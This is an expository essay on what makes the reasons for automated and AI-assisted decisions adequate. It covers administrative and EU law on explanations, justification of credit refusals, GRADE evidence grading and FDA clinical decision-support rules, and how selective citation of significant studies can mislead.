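Government agencies face a stricter rule, which is that a court can uphold their decisions only on the grounds they relied on at the time. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). The Securities and Exchange Commission had refused to let a company's managers convert shares they bought during its reorganisation into shares of the new company. It relied on earlier court decisions about managers' duties, which the Court found didn't support the refusal. In court the Commission also appealed to its own experience of reorganisations, but it hadn't relied on that experience when it made the decision, so the Court didn't uphold the refusal. The Commission reconsidered, gave its experience as the reason for the same result, and won in 1947.

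Suppose an American agency stops a woman's disability benefit, and the only reason in its letter is that a program flagged her file. She sues, and the agency's lawyers have a language model write an argument that she earns too much to qualify. Even if the argument's citations are all accurate, under *Chenery* the court could not uphold the decision on that ground. The agency could make a new decision based on her earnings, but then an official would have to adopt that reason and the woman could dispute it.

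The rule is easier to satisfy if the model writes its argument after the program flags the file but before an official signs the letter, because the agency has then given its reason at the right time. That reason may still not be genuine, a problem the Supreme Court faced in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had announced that the 2020 census would ask about citizenship because the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Internal records showed that he had wanted the question since early in his tenure and that his staff had looked for another department to request it. The Court found enough evidence to support a decision to ask the question, but it sent the case back because the stated reason "seems to have been contrived".

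By the same logic, the reason in the woman's letter would be genuine if the official had checked her earnings and stopped the benefit because of them, whatever made the program flag her. It would look contrived if the official signed every letter the program triggered and used the model to generate a reason. Courts rarely question whether an agency's stated reason is the real one, and the census case depended on an unusually revealing record. But with software, someone challenging the decision could change the woman's earnings to zero and run the program again. If it still flagged her, her earnings weren't necessary for the flag. That alone wouldn't prove pretext, since the Court accepts that an agency may have unstated reasons as well as its stated one.

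Neither rule helps much if a person can't find out the stated reason. Zeynep Pamuk, a political theorist at Oxford, gives an example in *Beyond Transparency: Democratizing Algorithmic Governance*. In March 2025 the US State Department announced that it would use an AI tool to search foreign students' social media for support for terrorist groups, and 1,400 visa revocations were reported in the first month and a half. The government first cited a 1952 immigration statute, then mentioned only a criminal-records check, and it gave the students no evidence.

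In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's highest court upheld a sentence even though the judge had seen a risk score from COMPAS, a commercial program whose developer kept its method secret. The court did so because the judge had independent grounds for the sentence. This is reasonable if those grounds alone would have led to the same sentence, but a judge who has already seen a high score may not be able to tell whether they would have.

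### European rights to an explanation

European law gives people more explicit rights to information about automated decisions. The two main laws are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the AI Act. Both use the word "explanation", but *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither defines it or expressly requires a justification. The table also includes the Consumer Credit Directive, which covers most consumer loans apart from mortgages.

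| Provision | Decisions it covers | What the person can obtain | Explanation or justification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences | Explanation |
| GDPR, Article 22 | The same | Protection from such decisions, with exceptions; under the main exceptions, human intervention and a chance to contest the decision | Neither expressly, though a contest invites a justification |
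| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on most of the high-risk systems in the Act's Annex III, if the person considers that they harm their health, safety or fundamental rights | The role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision | Explanation, and arguably part of a justification |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data | An explanation of the assessment, a chance to respond and a review | Explanation, with a review that can test the justification |

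In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. The ruling narrowed a loophole in the GDPR, whose rules on "solely automated" decisions seem to let a company avoid them by having an employee approve each result.

The Court's most important ruling on explanation is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that Article 15(1)(h) entitles her to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A complex formula isn't enough, because she couldn't understand it, but it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If a company claims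 that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which then balances her rights against the company's.

The phrase "actually applied" means the explanation must be faithful to how the decision was made. A well-argued letter about the woman's finances wouldn't be enough if the credit check had worked in some other way. The ruling also makes it hard to defend the older approach Górski describes, in which courts in Amsterdam and Austria required companies to disclose only how much each factor counts across all cases, because that wouldn't tell her what had happened in her own case.

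Article 86 of the AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a National Law Review article from July 2026, reports that an amending law postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for those in Annex III. People probably can't rely on Article 86 with confidence before then, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rules that define them are among those postponed. Somebody could still argue that it already applies, since it is in a different chapter from most of the postponed duties.

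Górski thinks Article 86 doesn't apply to credit scoring at all, because it excludes cases where other EU law already provides the same right. But the exclusion applies only "to the extent" that the other law provides that right, so Article 86 could still matter for mortgages, or for anything it requires that the Directive doesn't. EU countries have to apply the Directive from 20 November 2026.

Górski also argues that the explanation required by the Directive must include a legal justification, partly because it has to cover the "significance and effects" of the processing as well as its logic. This reason is weak, because the effect of processing on a decision is a cause of the decision, not a justification for it. His better argument is that consumers can't make much use of the right to respond, or to ask for a review, without reasons to argue against. European guidelines on the GDPR partly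 support his view, since under them companies should explain why they consider each category of data relevant. He reports that Berlin's data protection authority already requires a justification when a decision involves automated processing.

Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) note in *Two Means to an End Goal* that the laws give developers no guidelines for turning these rights into system requirements.

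### One refused loan, three ways

Tajouri and colleagues illustrate the choices with an invented applicant. He earns €900 a month, has a stable job and has defaulted on two recent debts. Suppose the lender's model uses only these three facts, estimates his risk of default at 0.8 and refuses anyone above 0.6.

A feature attribution method, which divides the score among the inputs, might report the following:

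$$0.4\ (\text{average}) + 0.2\ (\text{income}) + 0.3\ (\text{defaults}) - 0.1\ (\text{job}) = 0.8$$

The applicant learns from this that his defaults counted most against him, but not what income would have been enough or why two defaults should outweigh a stable job.

A *counterfactual* states a change that would have reversed the result. In one of Tajouri and colleagues' examples, the lender would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned at least €1,200 and had no defaults in the past year. This tells the applicant what to aim for, but not why the lender set those requirements. Other changes might also have worked, and the lender chooses which to mention. Designers usually prefer changes that people can make, which is helpful but can conceal discrimination. Górski gives the example of an applicant who would have got the loan if he had been 50 or younger. He can't change his age,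 but knowing this would be very useful in a complaint about age discrimination.

A justification would need more facts. Suppose the man wants €5,000 over three years at €160 a month and already pays €200 a month on other debts. The lender could write:

- **Facts:** Your income is €900 a month, and with this loan your repayments would come to €360, or 40% of it.
- **Contract:** The terms you asked for require €160 a month for 36 months. Our credit policy limits total repayments to 35% of income.
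- **Law:** Under the Consumer Credit Directive, we may lend only if our assessment indicates that you are likely to meet your obligations.
- **Conclusion:** We therefore can't offer this loan. We could consider one with repayments of up to €115 a month.

The man can challenge every step. If his latest payslip shows €1,100, his repayments would be only 33% of his income and the lender's argument would fail. He could also ask why the limit is 35%, since the Directive doesn't set that figure.

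But the lender's model didn't use his other debts or the size of the repayments. If he applies again for a loan at €115 a month, he will meet the 35% limit exactly, but his score will still be 0.8 and the lender will refuse him again. The letter gave a good reason for refusing the first loan, but misled him about what to do next. In the United States, Regulation B requires lenders to give the main reasons for a refusal, and its official commentary requires those reasons to describe factors the lender actually considered or scored.

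So the applicant needs a reason that both supports the refusal and helped cause it. The lender could provide one by making the 35% limit part of its decision process, or by explaining how his defaults affected the decision and defending their use.

### Does the person have to be convinced?

Researchers disagree about what makes a justification succeed. In *Beyond Explainability* (2022), Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer define a justification by reference to a norm outside the system, such as a law or an ethical principle. They also built Algocate, a framework in which people can question a decision and the decision-maker must defend it.

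Tajouri and colleagues hold that a justification succeeds when the person affected can accept the decision as legitimate, even though it goes against them. They don't require it to appeal to an external norm. They draw on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who studied how people reach agreement through open discussion, and the legal theorist Chaïm Perelman, who held that an argument succeeds by winning its audience's reasoned assent. They describe four ways a decision-maker can seek this acceptance: by appealing to technical accuracy, to legal or moral norms, to values the recipient shares, or to whatever holds up in an exchange of arguments. They favour the last when the two sides' interests conflict.

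They apply this to university admissions in France, where the national platform Parcoursup matches school-leavers to courses. Its designers defend it as technically sound and lawful. Rejected applicants seldom dispute that. They believe that good grades should earn a place on the course of their choice, and neither the designers' defence nor the standardised letters address this belief. About 23,000 of them appeal to the regional education authorities each year, and a single department can receive another 500 to 1,000 requests for reasons.

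However, a person's acceptance of a decision is a poor test of whether the decision deserves it. A rejected student may refuse to accept any reason, and a false reason may satisfy people. Tajouri and colleagues illustrate the second problem with an imagined company that rejects job applicants from outside an affluent neighbourhood. The company says it wants to support the local economy, but its real aim is to keep out poorer or minority candidates. They also report a case from a 2024 book on the French system. Regulations prohibit universities from selecting master's students by grades, but the director of one law programme said that staff did so anyway. The official platform then told rejected candidates that their level was "satisfactory", while those admitted were "excellent".

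An external norm helps here because a regulator can check the company's hiring against discrimination law even if every applicant believed the company's account. But somebody still has to find out what the filter does and why the company uses it. In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolářová and Schmude (2026) similarly warn that a justification without an accurate explanation can satisfy its reader while hiding discrimination. They want justifications that describe the values behind a system, present more than one point of view, invite challenge and suit the person receiving them.

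### Justifying the whole system

Pamuk argues that reasons for individual decisions, however good, leave out much of what the public needs to judge. She lists five things that a government could justify:

1. The decision in one person's case.
2. The rule or algorithm that produced it.
3. The choice of what the system should optimise.
4. How developers trained the system to do that, and how well it works.
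5. The system's effects on different groups in society.

She thinks governments should concentrate on the last three. She objects that counterfactuals give people a way to get what they want while increasing the state's power over them. She imagines a child protection system that tells parents how to keep their child, perhaps by getting mental health treatment or moving house. With so much at stake, they would probably comply even if the advice made no sense to them, and they would have no way to question the system.

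Pamuk objects that technical transparency mainly empowers experts. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a program to estimate children's risk of maltreatment and has been unusually open about it, publishing its methods and commissioning outside evaluations. Researchers still disagree about whether the program is biased. Pamuk says county officials have never publicly justified the program's goals and trade-offs in a forum that reaches the families most affected.

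The example that best supports her view is the algorithm that replaced A-level exams in England in 2020, during the pandemic. It combined each school's past results with teachers' rankings of their pupils, and almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected. Strong students at large state schools did worst. Such a student would have learned from a counterfactual that they needed a higher ranking, but that wouldn't have addressed the real problem. According to Pamuk, the algorithm broke no law. The public turned against the algorithm after the government explained that the aim was to prevent grade inflation and keep results close to past averages, and showed how this had affected different schools. Two senior officials left their posts. Pamuk acknowledges that the algorithm didn't use machine learning, but a learned system would involve the same kinds of choice.

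The choice of target can also explain an individual result. *Mathematical Decisions & Non-causal Elements of Explainable AI* (Kasirzadeh, 2019) describes Nora, a competent candidate whom a hiring algorithm rejects. If the company defines a good employee as one who will stay a long time, that definition is part of the reason for her rejection, but a list of her own characteristics wouldn't reveal it.

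Pamuk's approach, like the public disclosures that Loi and colleagues propose, does little for someone whose own case went wrong. A public debate might change the lender's 35% limit, but it wouldn't correct the applicant's payslip. *Contestability* covers demands for reasons about both the system and a person's own case. *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023) defines contestable systems as open to human intervention during design and development as well as after a decision. Muralidharan and Savulescu argue that knowing why a decision is correct is more useful for contesting it than seeing how the algorithm works. That is true when the dispute is about whether the decision was right, but a person who suspects that the stated reason is a pretext needs to know how the decision was made.

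### Evidence from people

Few studies have tested these ideas on people affected by the decisions. The most relevant example that Kolářová and Schmude cite is a 2019 project by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues, who worked with people involved in a food donation service. Participants helped decide how an algorithm should weigh factors such as travel time and the recipients' income. Taking part made them more willing to accept its decisions, even when it didn't send a donation where they preferred. The result is encouraging, but participants had influence over the rules as well as reasons for them, so the effect can't be credited to the reasons alone.

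Reuben Binns and colleagues (2018) tested four styles of explanation on participants who read about imaginary decisions, including loan applications. The style affected how fair a decision seemed mainly when the same person saw several styles. When each person saw only one, differences between the scenarios hid any effect. The second setup is closer to real life, since a refused borrower normally receives a single letter. Górski has shown lawyers the output of feature attribution methods and reports that they found it alien and weren't sure what to do with it.

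These studies measured acceptance, perceived fairness and understanding. Kolářová and Schmude report no tests of their own proposals, and they list how to measure successful contestation as an open question. Researchers could give people a mixture of correct and incorrect refusals, with the reasons presented as feature weights, a counterfactual or a justification. They could then count how often people challenged the incorrect refusals and accepted the correct ones. A form of reasons that led people to accept both would score well on satisfaction without protecting them from incorrect refusals.

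## What makes a medical recommendation warranted?

Doctors who write treatment guidelines usually have to show how good their evidence is. Many guideline panels now use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), a method that an international group of researchers began developing in 2000. Its users include the World Health Organization (WHO) and Cochrane, a network that publishes systematic reviews, which gather all the research on a question.

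### How GRADE works

GRADE separates two judgments. The *certainty of evidence* is how confident the panel is that an estimated effect is close to the true one, and it can be high, moderate, low or very low. The *strength of a recommendation*, strong or conditional, is how confident the panel is that following the advice would do more good than harm. The process goes roughly like this:

1. The panel fixes a question: which patients, which treatment, compared with what, and which outcomes matter most.
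2. Reviewers find the relevant studies and combine their results for each outcome. This gives an estimated effect and a confidence interval, which is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data.
3. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high certainty. Evidence from observational studies, in which nobody assigns the treatments, starts at low, because patients who get a drug often differ from those who don't.
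4. Reviewers lower the certainty for any of five reasons, usually by one level each, or two if the problem is very serious.
5. They can raise it for any of three reasons, which mostly apply to observational studies.
6. The overall certainty is the lowest certainty among the outcomes that are critical to the decision.
7. The panel then weighs benefits against harms, along with patients' values and the cost, and decides how strong the recommendation should be.

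| Reason to lower certainty | Example |
|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Doctors knew who was getting the new drug and watched those patients more closely |
| Inconsistency | Some trials found a large benefit and others found harm, and nobody can say why |
| Indirectness | The trials used a different dose, studied younger patients or measured a blood test instead of strokes |
| Imprecision | The confidence interval runs from a worthwhile benefit to a harm |
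| Publication bias | A company published its favourable trials and held back the rest |

The first reason to raise certainty is a large effect, conventionally one that at least doubles or halves a risk. The second is a dose-response pattern, in which more of the drug produces more of the effect. The third is that the likely biases would have hidden the effect, as when sicker patients got the drug and still did better.

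In GRADE's terms, the evidence on whether 2.5 mg of apixaban is better than 5 mg for the 82-year-old woman is indirect, because ARISTOTLE didn't compare the two doses with each other, and imprecise, because few of its patients qualified for the lower dose. A panel might well lower the certainty by one level for each reason and rate it low.

The certainty of the evidence and the strength of a recommendation often go together, but not always. If a patient on warfarin is bleeding into the brain, panels can strongly recommend reversing the drug even when the evidence is low-certainty, because the patient may otherwise die. A panel could also be highly certain that a drug prevents a few strokes and causes a few bleeds, but recommend it only conditionally because sensible patients would make different choices.

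### One recommendation, from trials to grade

In September 2020 WHO strongly recommended corticosteroids, such as 6 mg of dexamethasone a day, for patients with severe or critical COVID-19. It also made a conditional recommendation against them for patients with milder illness. The evidence on deaths within 28 days looked like this:

| Patients | Evidence | Deaths per 1,000 without the drug | Relative risk with the drug (95% interval) | Change in deaths per 1,000 | Certainty |
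|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 7 trials, 1,703 patients | 415 | 0.79 (0.70 to 0.90) | 87 fewer (41 to 124 fewer) | Moderate |
| Severe | 1 trial, 3,883 patients | 334 | 0.80 (0.70 to 0.92) | 67 fewer (27 to 100 fewer) | Moderate |
| Non-severe | 1 trial, 1,535 patients | 176 | 1.22 (0.93 to 1.61) | 39 more (12 fewer to 107 more) | Low |

The relative risk is the risk of death with the drug divided by the risk without it. For critical patients, 415 × 0.79 is about 328 deaths per 1,000, or 87 fewer. All this evidence came from randomised trials, so its certainty rating started at high. The panel lowered the rating one level for risk of bias, mainly because much of the evidence came from trials in which doctors and patients knew who was getting the drug. For non-severe patients, it took off another level for imprecision, since the interval includes both a small benefit and a substantial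 harm.

The recommendation for the sicker patients was strong even though the certainty of the evidence was only moderate. A cheap, widely available drug probably prevented dozens of deaths per 1,000 patients, and the known harms of a short course, such as raised blood sugar, were small by comparison.

### What a single citation leaves out

Suppose an assistant had answered a question about dexamethasone by linking to CoDEX, one of the seven trials in critically ill patients. In this Brazilian trial of 299 patients, the hazard ratio for death, which compares the rates of death with and without the drug, was 0.97 (95% interval 0.72 to 1.31). The assistant could accurately report that CoDEX found no significant difference in deaths, and a citation checker would pass the claim. But the interval is wide enough to include the benefit that the seven trials showed when combined. A reader who saw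 only CoDEX would probably conclude that the drug doesn't prevent deaths.

An observational study could have been even more misleading. A 2019 Cochrane review combined observational studies of corticosteroids for influenza and found that the odds of death were nearly four times as high among patients who received them, most likely because doctors gave the drugs to the patients who were already sickest. The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low, but an assistant that cited one of these studies without that rating could have made corticosteroids look deadly. The evidence was also indirect for a patient with COVID-19, because it came from patients with influenza.

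In both cases the assistant would miss the other studies, the reasons to doubt its source and the panel's judgment about what to do. It could avoid much of this by citing the guideline, with its grade and date. The doctor would still have to decide whether the guideline fits her patient.

### Evidence about other people

RECOVERY, the British trial behind most of the dexamethasone evidence, found that the drug reduced deaths by about a sixth across all 6,425 patients. This is true of the group as a whole, but it would be a bad reason to treat a patient who didn't need oxygen. Among such patients, deaths were somewhat more common with the drug, though the difference could have been due to chance.

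Subgroup results can mislead too. In ISIS-2, a large trial of aspirin after heart attacks, aspirin seemed slightly harmful for patients born under Gemini or Libra. The trial report included this result as a warning, since dividing any trial's patients into enough groups will produce some differences by chance. The dexamethasone result is much more credible because the researchers chose the groups in advance, the benefit increased steadily with the severity of the illness, and there is a plausible reason for it. Dexamethasone suppresses the immune response, which causes much of the damage in severe COVID-19 but helps clear the virus early on.

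Even if a drug has the same relative effect on everyone, its benefit depends on a patient's risk without it. If $p_0$ is that risk and $RR$ is the relative risk, the absolute reduction is

$$p_0\,(1-RR)$$

In ARISTOTLE, strokes and related clots were about 0.79 times as frequent on apixaban as on warfarin. Corticosteroids have almost exactly the same relative effect on deaths in critical COVID-19, where they prevent 87 deaths per 1,000 patients in a month. Apixaban prevented about 3 events per 1,000 patients a year, because the risk on warfarin was only 1.6% a year. A patient whose yearly risk on warfarin was 5% could expect about three times the average benefit from apixaban.

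Some patients aren't represented in a trial. ARISTOTLE excluded people with a creatinine above 2.5 mg/dL, so its results provide no direct evidence about those with severe kidney disease. Citing the trial for such a patient would be a mistake, but if the claim was only that apixaban works better than warfarin, checking it against the source wouldn't reveal the error.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cite What You Explore*, built a system that scores support and fit to the patient separately. It predicts whether somebody leaving hospital will later develop one of eight conditions, such as a stroke or heart failure. To do this, a language model explores a knowledge graph, a network of medical concepts joined by links such as "atrial fibrillation raises the risk of clots". Each link $e$ gets a score

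$$\phi(e)=s(e)\times r(e)$$

where $s(e)$ measures its support in curated databases and research abstracts, and $r(e)$ measures its relevance to the patient. Multiplying them means that a link needs both to score well.

Support and relevance were only weakly correlated (0.228) across 40,000 observations. Of the 20,000 with above-median support, 8,416 (42%) had below-median relevance, compared with the 50% expected if the scores were unrelated. The system selected 66.5% of the links above the median on both scores, but only about 31% of those above it on just one.

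These scores are rough substitutes for what a doctor would want to know. More than half of the support score comes from how closely the wording of abstracts matches the link, so an abstract that refuted the link might still raise the score. The system learned the relevance score while training to predict diagnoses, and no clinician rated either score. Chen and colleagues had already removed the links with the weakest support, which may have lowered the correlation. The exact correlation therefore shouldn't be applied to treatment advice, but the distinction between support and relevance should, because a well-supported fact can easily be irrelevant to the patient being treated.

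Their training experiments also showed that good predictions don't guarantee relevant citations. When they removed the part of the reward for citation integrity, the predictions hardly changed, but the share of citations that an LLM judge rated relevant fell substantially. With that reward in place, the judge rated 77% and 74% of citations relevant on two sets of hospital records. When the system finds too little evidence, it relies on the patient's record alone and gives no citations, as it did in 16% and 20% of cases.

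### Independent review in US law

American law makes a doctor's ability to check a recommendation part of the definition of a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes decision-support software from that definition if it meets four criteria:

1. **Inputs:** It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors, such as the trace of a heartbeat.
2. **Information:** It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record, a clinical study or a guideline.
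3. **Recommendations:** It supports or advises a health professional.
4. **Independent review:** It is meant to let that professional review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance that replaced the 2022 version, gives the agency's current interpretation. In the FDA's view, software that recommends one specific treatment instead of a set of options fails the recommendations criterion. But the agency doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other requirements. The guidance's examples of what can escape regulation include software that recommends a drug in line with its current label. An assistant that tells a doctor to give the woman 2.5 mg of apixaban could therefore escape regulation if the doctor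 can review the basis for the advice. If it gave the same advice directly to the woman, it would be a device.

Software for urgent decisions fails the independent-review criterion, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to check anything. FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026) explain in their presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that the agency previously dealt with urgency under the recommendations criterion. The law firm Covington doubts that this change matters much, and points out in *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) that the FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

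The table applies the FDA's recommendations on independent review to the apixaban assistant.

| What the doctor should be able to see | For the apixaban assistant |
|---|---|
| The purpose, intended users and patients | Helps doctors choose a routine dose for adults with nonvalvular atrial fibrillation |
| The inputs it needs | Diagnosis, age, weight, creatinine and other medicines, with instructions on how to obtain them |
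| How it was developed and tested, in plain language | The general method, the data behind it, and its results on patients like hers |
| How the logic applies to this patient, and what is unknown | "Meets two of three criteria: age and weight. No recent creatinine in the record." |
| The sources | The current label, with its date and a link |

A language model can easily write the patient-specific part. The part on development and testing is harder, particularly if the assistant's developer built it on another company's model and doesn't know what the training data contained. Covington lists AI among the subjects the guidance doesn't address, although the guidance does mention AI as one of the methods developers may have to describe.

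Two examples in the FDA's guidance (FDA, 2026) show what the agency expects of citations. Both involve software that ranks drugs by searching a database of clinical studies for patients like the one being treated. The program for cancer drugs passes. It identifies the full study reports, summarises the strength of each study (such as its size, whether it was randomised and what it compared), and says which studies most closely match the patient. The program for depression fails because it doesn't provide the full reports or identify the closest studies.

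So a language model that cites studies would have to let the doctor open them, see how strong they are and judge whether the patients in them resemble her own. A list of relevant links wouldn't be enough. These checks cover several of the questions in GRADE, though the FDA doesn't ask for a grade of the whole body of evidence.

A third example, a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, fails partly because doctors can't tell which variables influenced its recommendations. Identifying those variables would help explain a recommendation, whereas full study reports help justify it. A language model might appear to do both by writing that the woman's age and weight led to the lower dose. The guidance doesn't describe a way to test whether such a statement accurately reflects the model's reasoning. It says that some developers may need usability testing, but a doctor can find a false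 statement easy to use.

Passing the test doesn't show that the advice is good either. The statutory criteria set no minimum accuracy, and software that meets them avoids FDA device review. Software that doesn't meet them can still reach patients if its maker satisfies the device rules, which may require evidence of how well it performs. The law therefore provides one route for software whose reasons a doctor can check and another for software that has to be trusted on evidence of its performance, much as paracetamol was.

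The FDA is reconsidering the second route for generative AI, including language models. Its August 2026 discussion paper, summarised in National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), proposes assessing these devices somewhat as medical schools assess doctors. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), developers would first test a device's knowledge, safety and communication on benchmarks, then confirm its performance in real or realistic clinical conditions. This second step could range from a retrospective study of patient records to a randomised trial.

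The paper sets no requirements. Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) reports that patients, clinicians and companies sent hundreds of comments. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says formal guidance is still to come.

### Whether language models can grade evidence

An assistant could look up a guideline's grade, but for the many questions that have no guideline, it would have to judge the evidence itself. Experts don't always agree on these judgments. In a 2013 study by Reem Mustafa and colleagues, agreement between two experienced raters was about 0.7 with GRADE and about 0.3 without it, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

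Models can do parts of the job. In 2024 Honghao Lai and colleagues had ChatGPT and Claude assess the risk of bias in 30 randomised trials. ChatGPT's judgments were correct about 85% of the time and Claude's about 90%. Weighing several studies together seems harder. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak and colleagues (2025) gave 24 models the studies behind 100 systematic reviews and asked what those studies showed. DeepSeek V3 matched the reviewers' conclusions 62% of the time and GPT-4.1 60%. The models were overconfident, and none was as sceptical of low-quality findings as the human experts.

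Models also have trouble stating certainty correctly when they summarise a single study. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, examined 4,900 summaries by ten models. The odds of a summary making a broader claim than the original text supported were nearly five times as high for the models as for human experts (odds ratio 4.85, 95% interval 3.06 to 7.70). Typically, "the drug reduced strokes in these patients" becomes "the drug reduces strokes", which removes information a doctor needs to judge whether the result applies to her patient. Instructing the models to avoid inaccuracies made the problem worse.

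Models have also handled retracted studies badly, although these are a simpler problem. Thelwall and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, asked GPT-4o-mini to assess the quality of 217 articles, 30 times each. Journals had retracted these articles, or they had attracted other serious concerns, but none of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or the relevant errors. When asked whether 61 claims from retracted articles were true, the model answered positively about two-thirds of the time.

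All these models are old by the standards of late 2026, and GPT-4o-mini was small even for its time. Newer models that search the literature may do better. Developers don't need to wait for models with better judgment to catch retractions, because medical databases mark retracted articles and ordinary software can check every citation before a doctor sees it. No comparable check exists for indirectness, which depends on the patient.

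### Whether using an assistant improves care

A system that grades evidence perfectly might still not help patients, because doctors could ignore it, misread it or already know what it tells them. Finding out whether it helps requires comparing care with and without the system.

In a randomised trial that Goh and colleagues published in 2025, 92 doctors made treatment decisions about written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those with only the usual resources (95% interval 2.7 to 10.2), though they spent longer on each case. Written cases present the relevant facts tidily, so the result is indirect evidence about care on a busy ward.

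Korom and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 real patient visits at 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi. Some clinicians had a tool, developed by Penda and OpenAI, that read their notes during a visit and interrupted them only when it detected a possible serious mistake. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the notes and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

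This is encouraging, but a GRADE panel would probably lower the certainty. The reviewers judged care from the notes, and a tool that comments on notes may improve the notes more than the care. Errors are also only an indirect measure of health. When staff contacted patients afterwards, 3.8% of those in the tool group and 4.3% of the others said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI also had an interest in the result.

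The best evidence that AI advice can save lives comes from a different kind of system, a neural network that reads electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) and alerts doctors to patients at high risk of dying. In 2024 Chin-Sheng Lin and colleagues reported a randomised trial of this system with 15,965 hospital patients in Taiwan. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% of the others (hazard ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99).

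That interval nearly includes no effect, so a second trial would be valuable. But the outcome is death, and the trial measured it directly. The network gave no citations, and because it analyses heart traces, it couldn't qualify for the American exemption for reviewable software. Doctors still had a reason to act on its alerts, since patients whose doctors received them were less likely to die. Neither this trial nor the Nairobi study compared the same advice with and without sources, so they can't show whether citations would have helped.

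## What makes a scientific claim warranted?

The Taiwanese trial of heart-trace alerts would be much less convincing if nineteen other hospitals had tried similar alerts and seen no fall in deaths. Even a careful reader couldn't discover this from the trial report. How far a claim deserves belief depends on all the available evidence, including the parts its supporters leave out. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this principle the *requirement of total evidence*.

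Scientists expect more of a claim than a supporting reference can provide. Researchers should state how uncertain their results are, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and face criticism from people who gain nothing if the result is right.

### How often a significant result is true

In many fields, a result counts as statistically significant if data at least as extreme would occur less than 5% of the time when no effect exists. The epidemiologist John Ioannidis explained in 2005 that the chance of a significant result being true also depends on how plausible the hypothesis was beforehand (the *prior*) and how likely the study was to detect a real effect (its *power*). The common belief that a significant result has a 95% chance of being true is therefore mistaken.

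Imagine that researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 10% are true, in studies with 80% power. They detect 80 of the 100 real effects. Of the 900 hypotheses that are false, 5%, or 45, produce a significant result by chance. The probability that a significant result is true is therefore

$$\frac{0.1\times 0.8}{0.1\times 0.8+0.9\times 0.05}=\frac{0.08}{0.125}=0.64$$

How strongly a statistically significant result supports a claim depends partly on how likely the hypothesis was to be true before the study and on the study's power, its chance of detecting a real effect. Suppose that 10% of the hypotheses tested in a field are true, and that studies have 80% power and use a 5% significance threshold. About 64% of the significant results will then be true and more than a third will be false, even if every researcher is honest. If half the hypotheses were true, 94% of the significant results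 would be true. If only 10% were true and the studies had 20% power, 31% would be true.

An assistant may have perfect support for writing "a study found that this drug prevents migraines", but if it leaves out "a study found that", the remaining claim could easily be false.

### One significant study out of twenty

Now imagine an effect that doesn't exist, which 20 independent teams have studied. Each team has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing, so the chance that at least one of them gets a significant result is

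$$1-0.95^{20}=0.64$$

(The match with the previous figure is a coincidence.) A system that searches all 20 studies for evidence of the effect therefore has a 64% chance of finding at least one significant result to cite. If the result also has to point in the right direction, the figure is about 40%, because half of the chance findings point the other way. The cited study exists, is about the right subject and reports the result the system attributes to it.

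The citation is still weak evidence. If the effect were real and each study had 80% power, at least one of the 20 would almost certainly detect it, so finding a significant study is only about 1.6 times (1/0.64) as likely when the effect is real as when it isn't. For one study that somebody chose before knowing its result, the ratio is 0.80/0.05, or 16. The table shows how this changes the probability of a hypothesis with a prior of 10%.

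| What the reader learns | Probability that the effect is real |
|---|---|
| There was one study, and it was significant | 64% |
| There were 20 studies, and at least one was significant | 15% |
| There were 20 studies, and exactly 1 was significant | Practically 0% |
| There were 20 studies, and exactly 7 were significant | 5% |
| There were 20 studies, and exactly 8 were significant | 78% |

The jump between seven and eight is sharper than it would be in practice, because the calculation assumes that every study had exactly 80% power. But the same accurate citation could appear in every row, and a reader who sees only that citation can't tell which row applies. So a system that cites studies should also report where it searched, how many relevant studies it found and which of them went against the claim. It should do this even if nobody meant to mislead, since a search for "evidence that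 the drug works" tends to return studies in which the drug worked.

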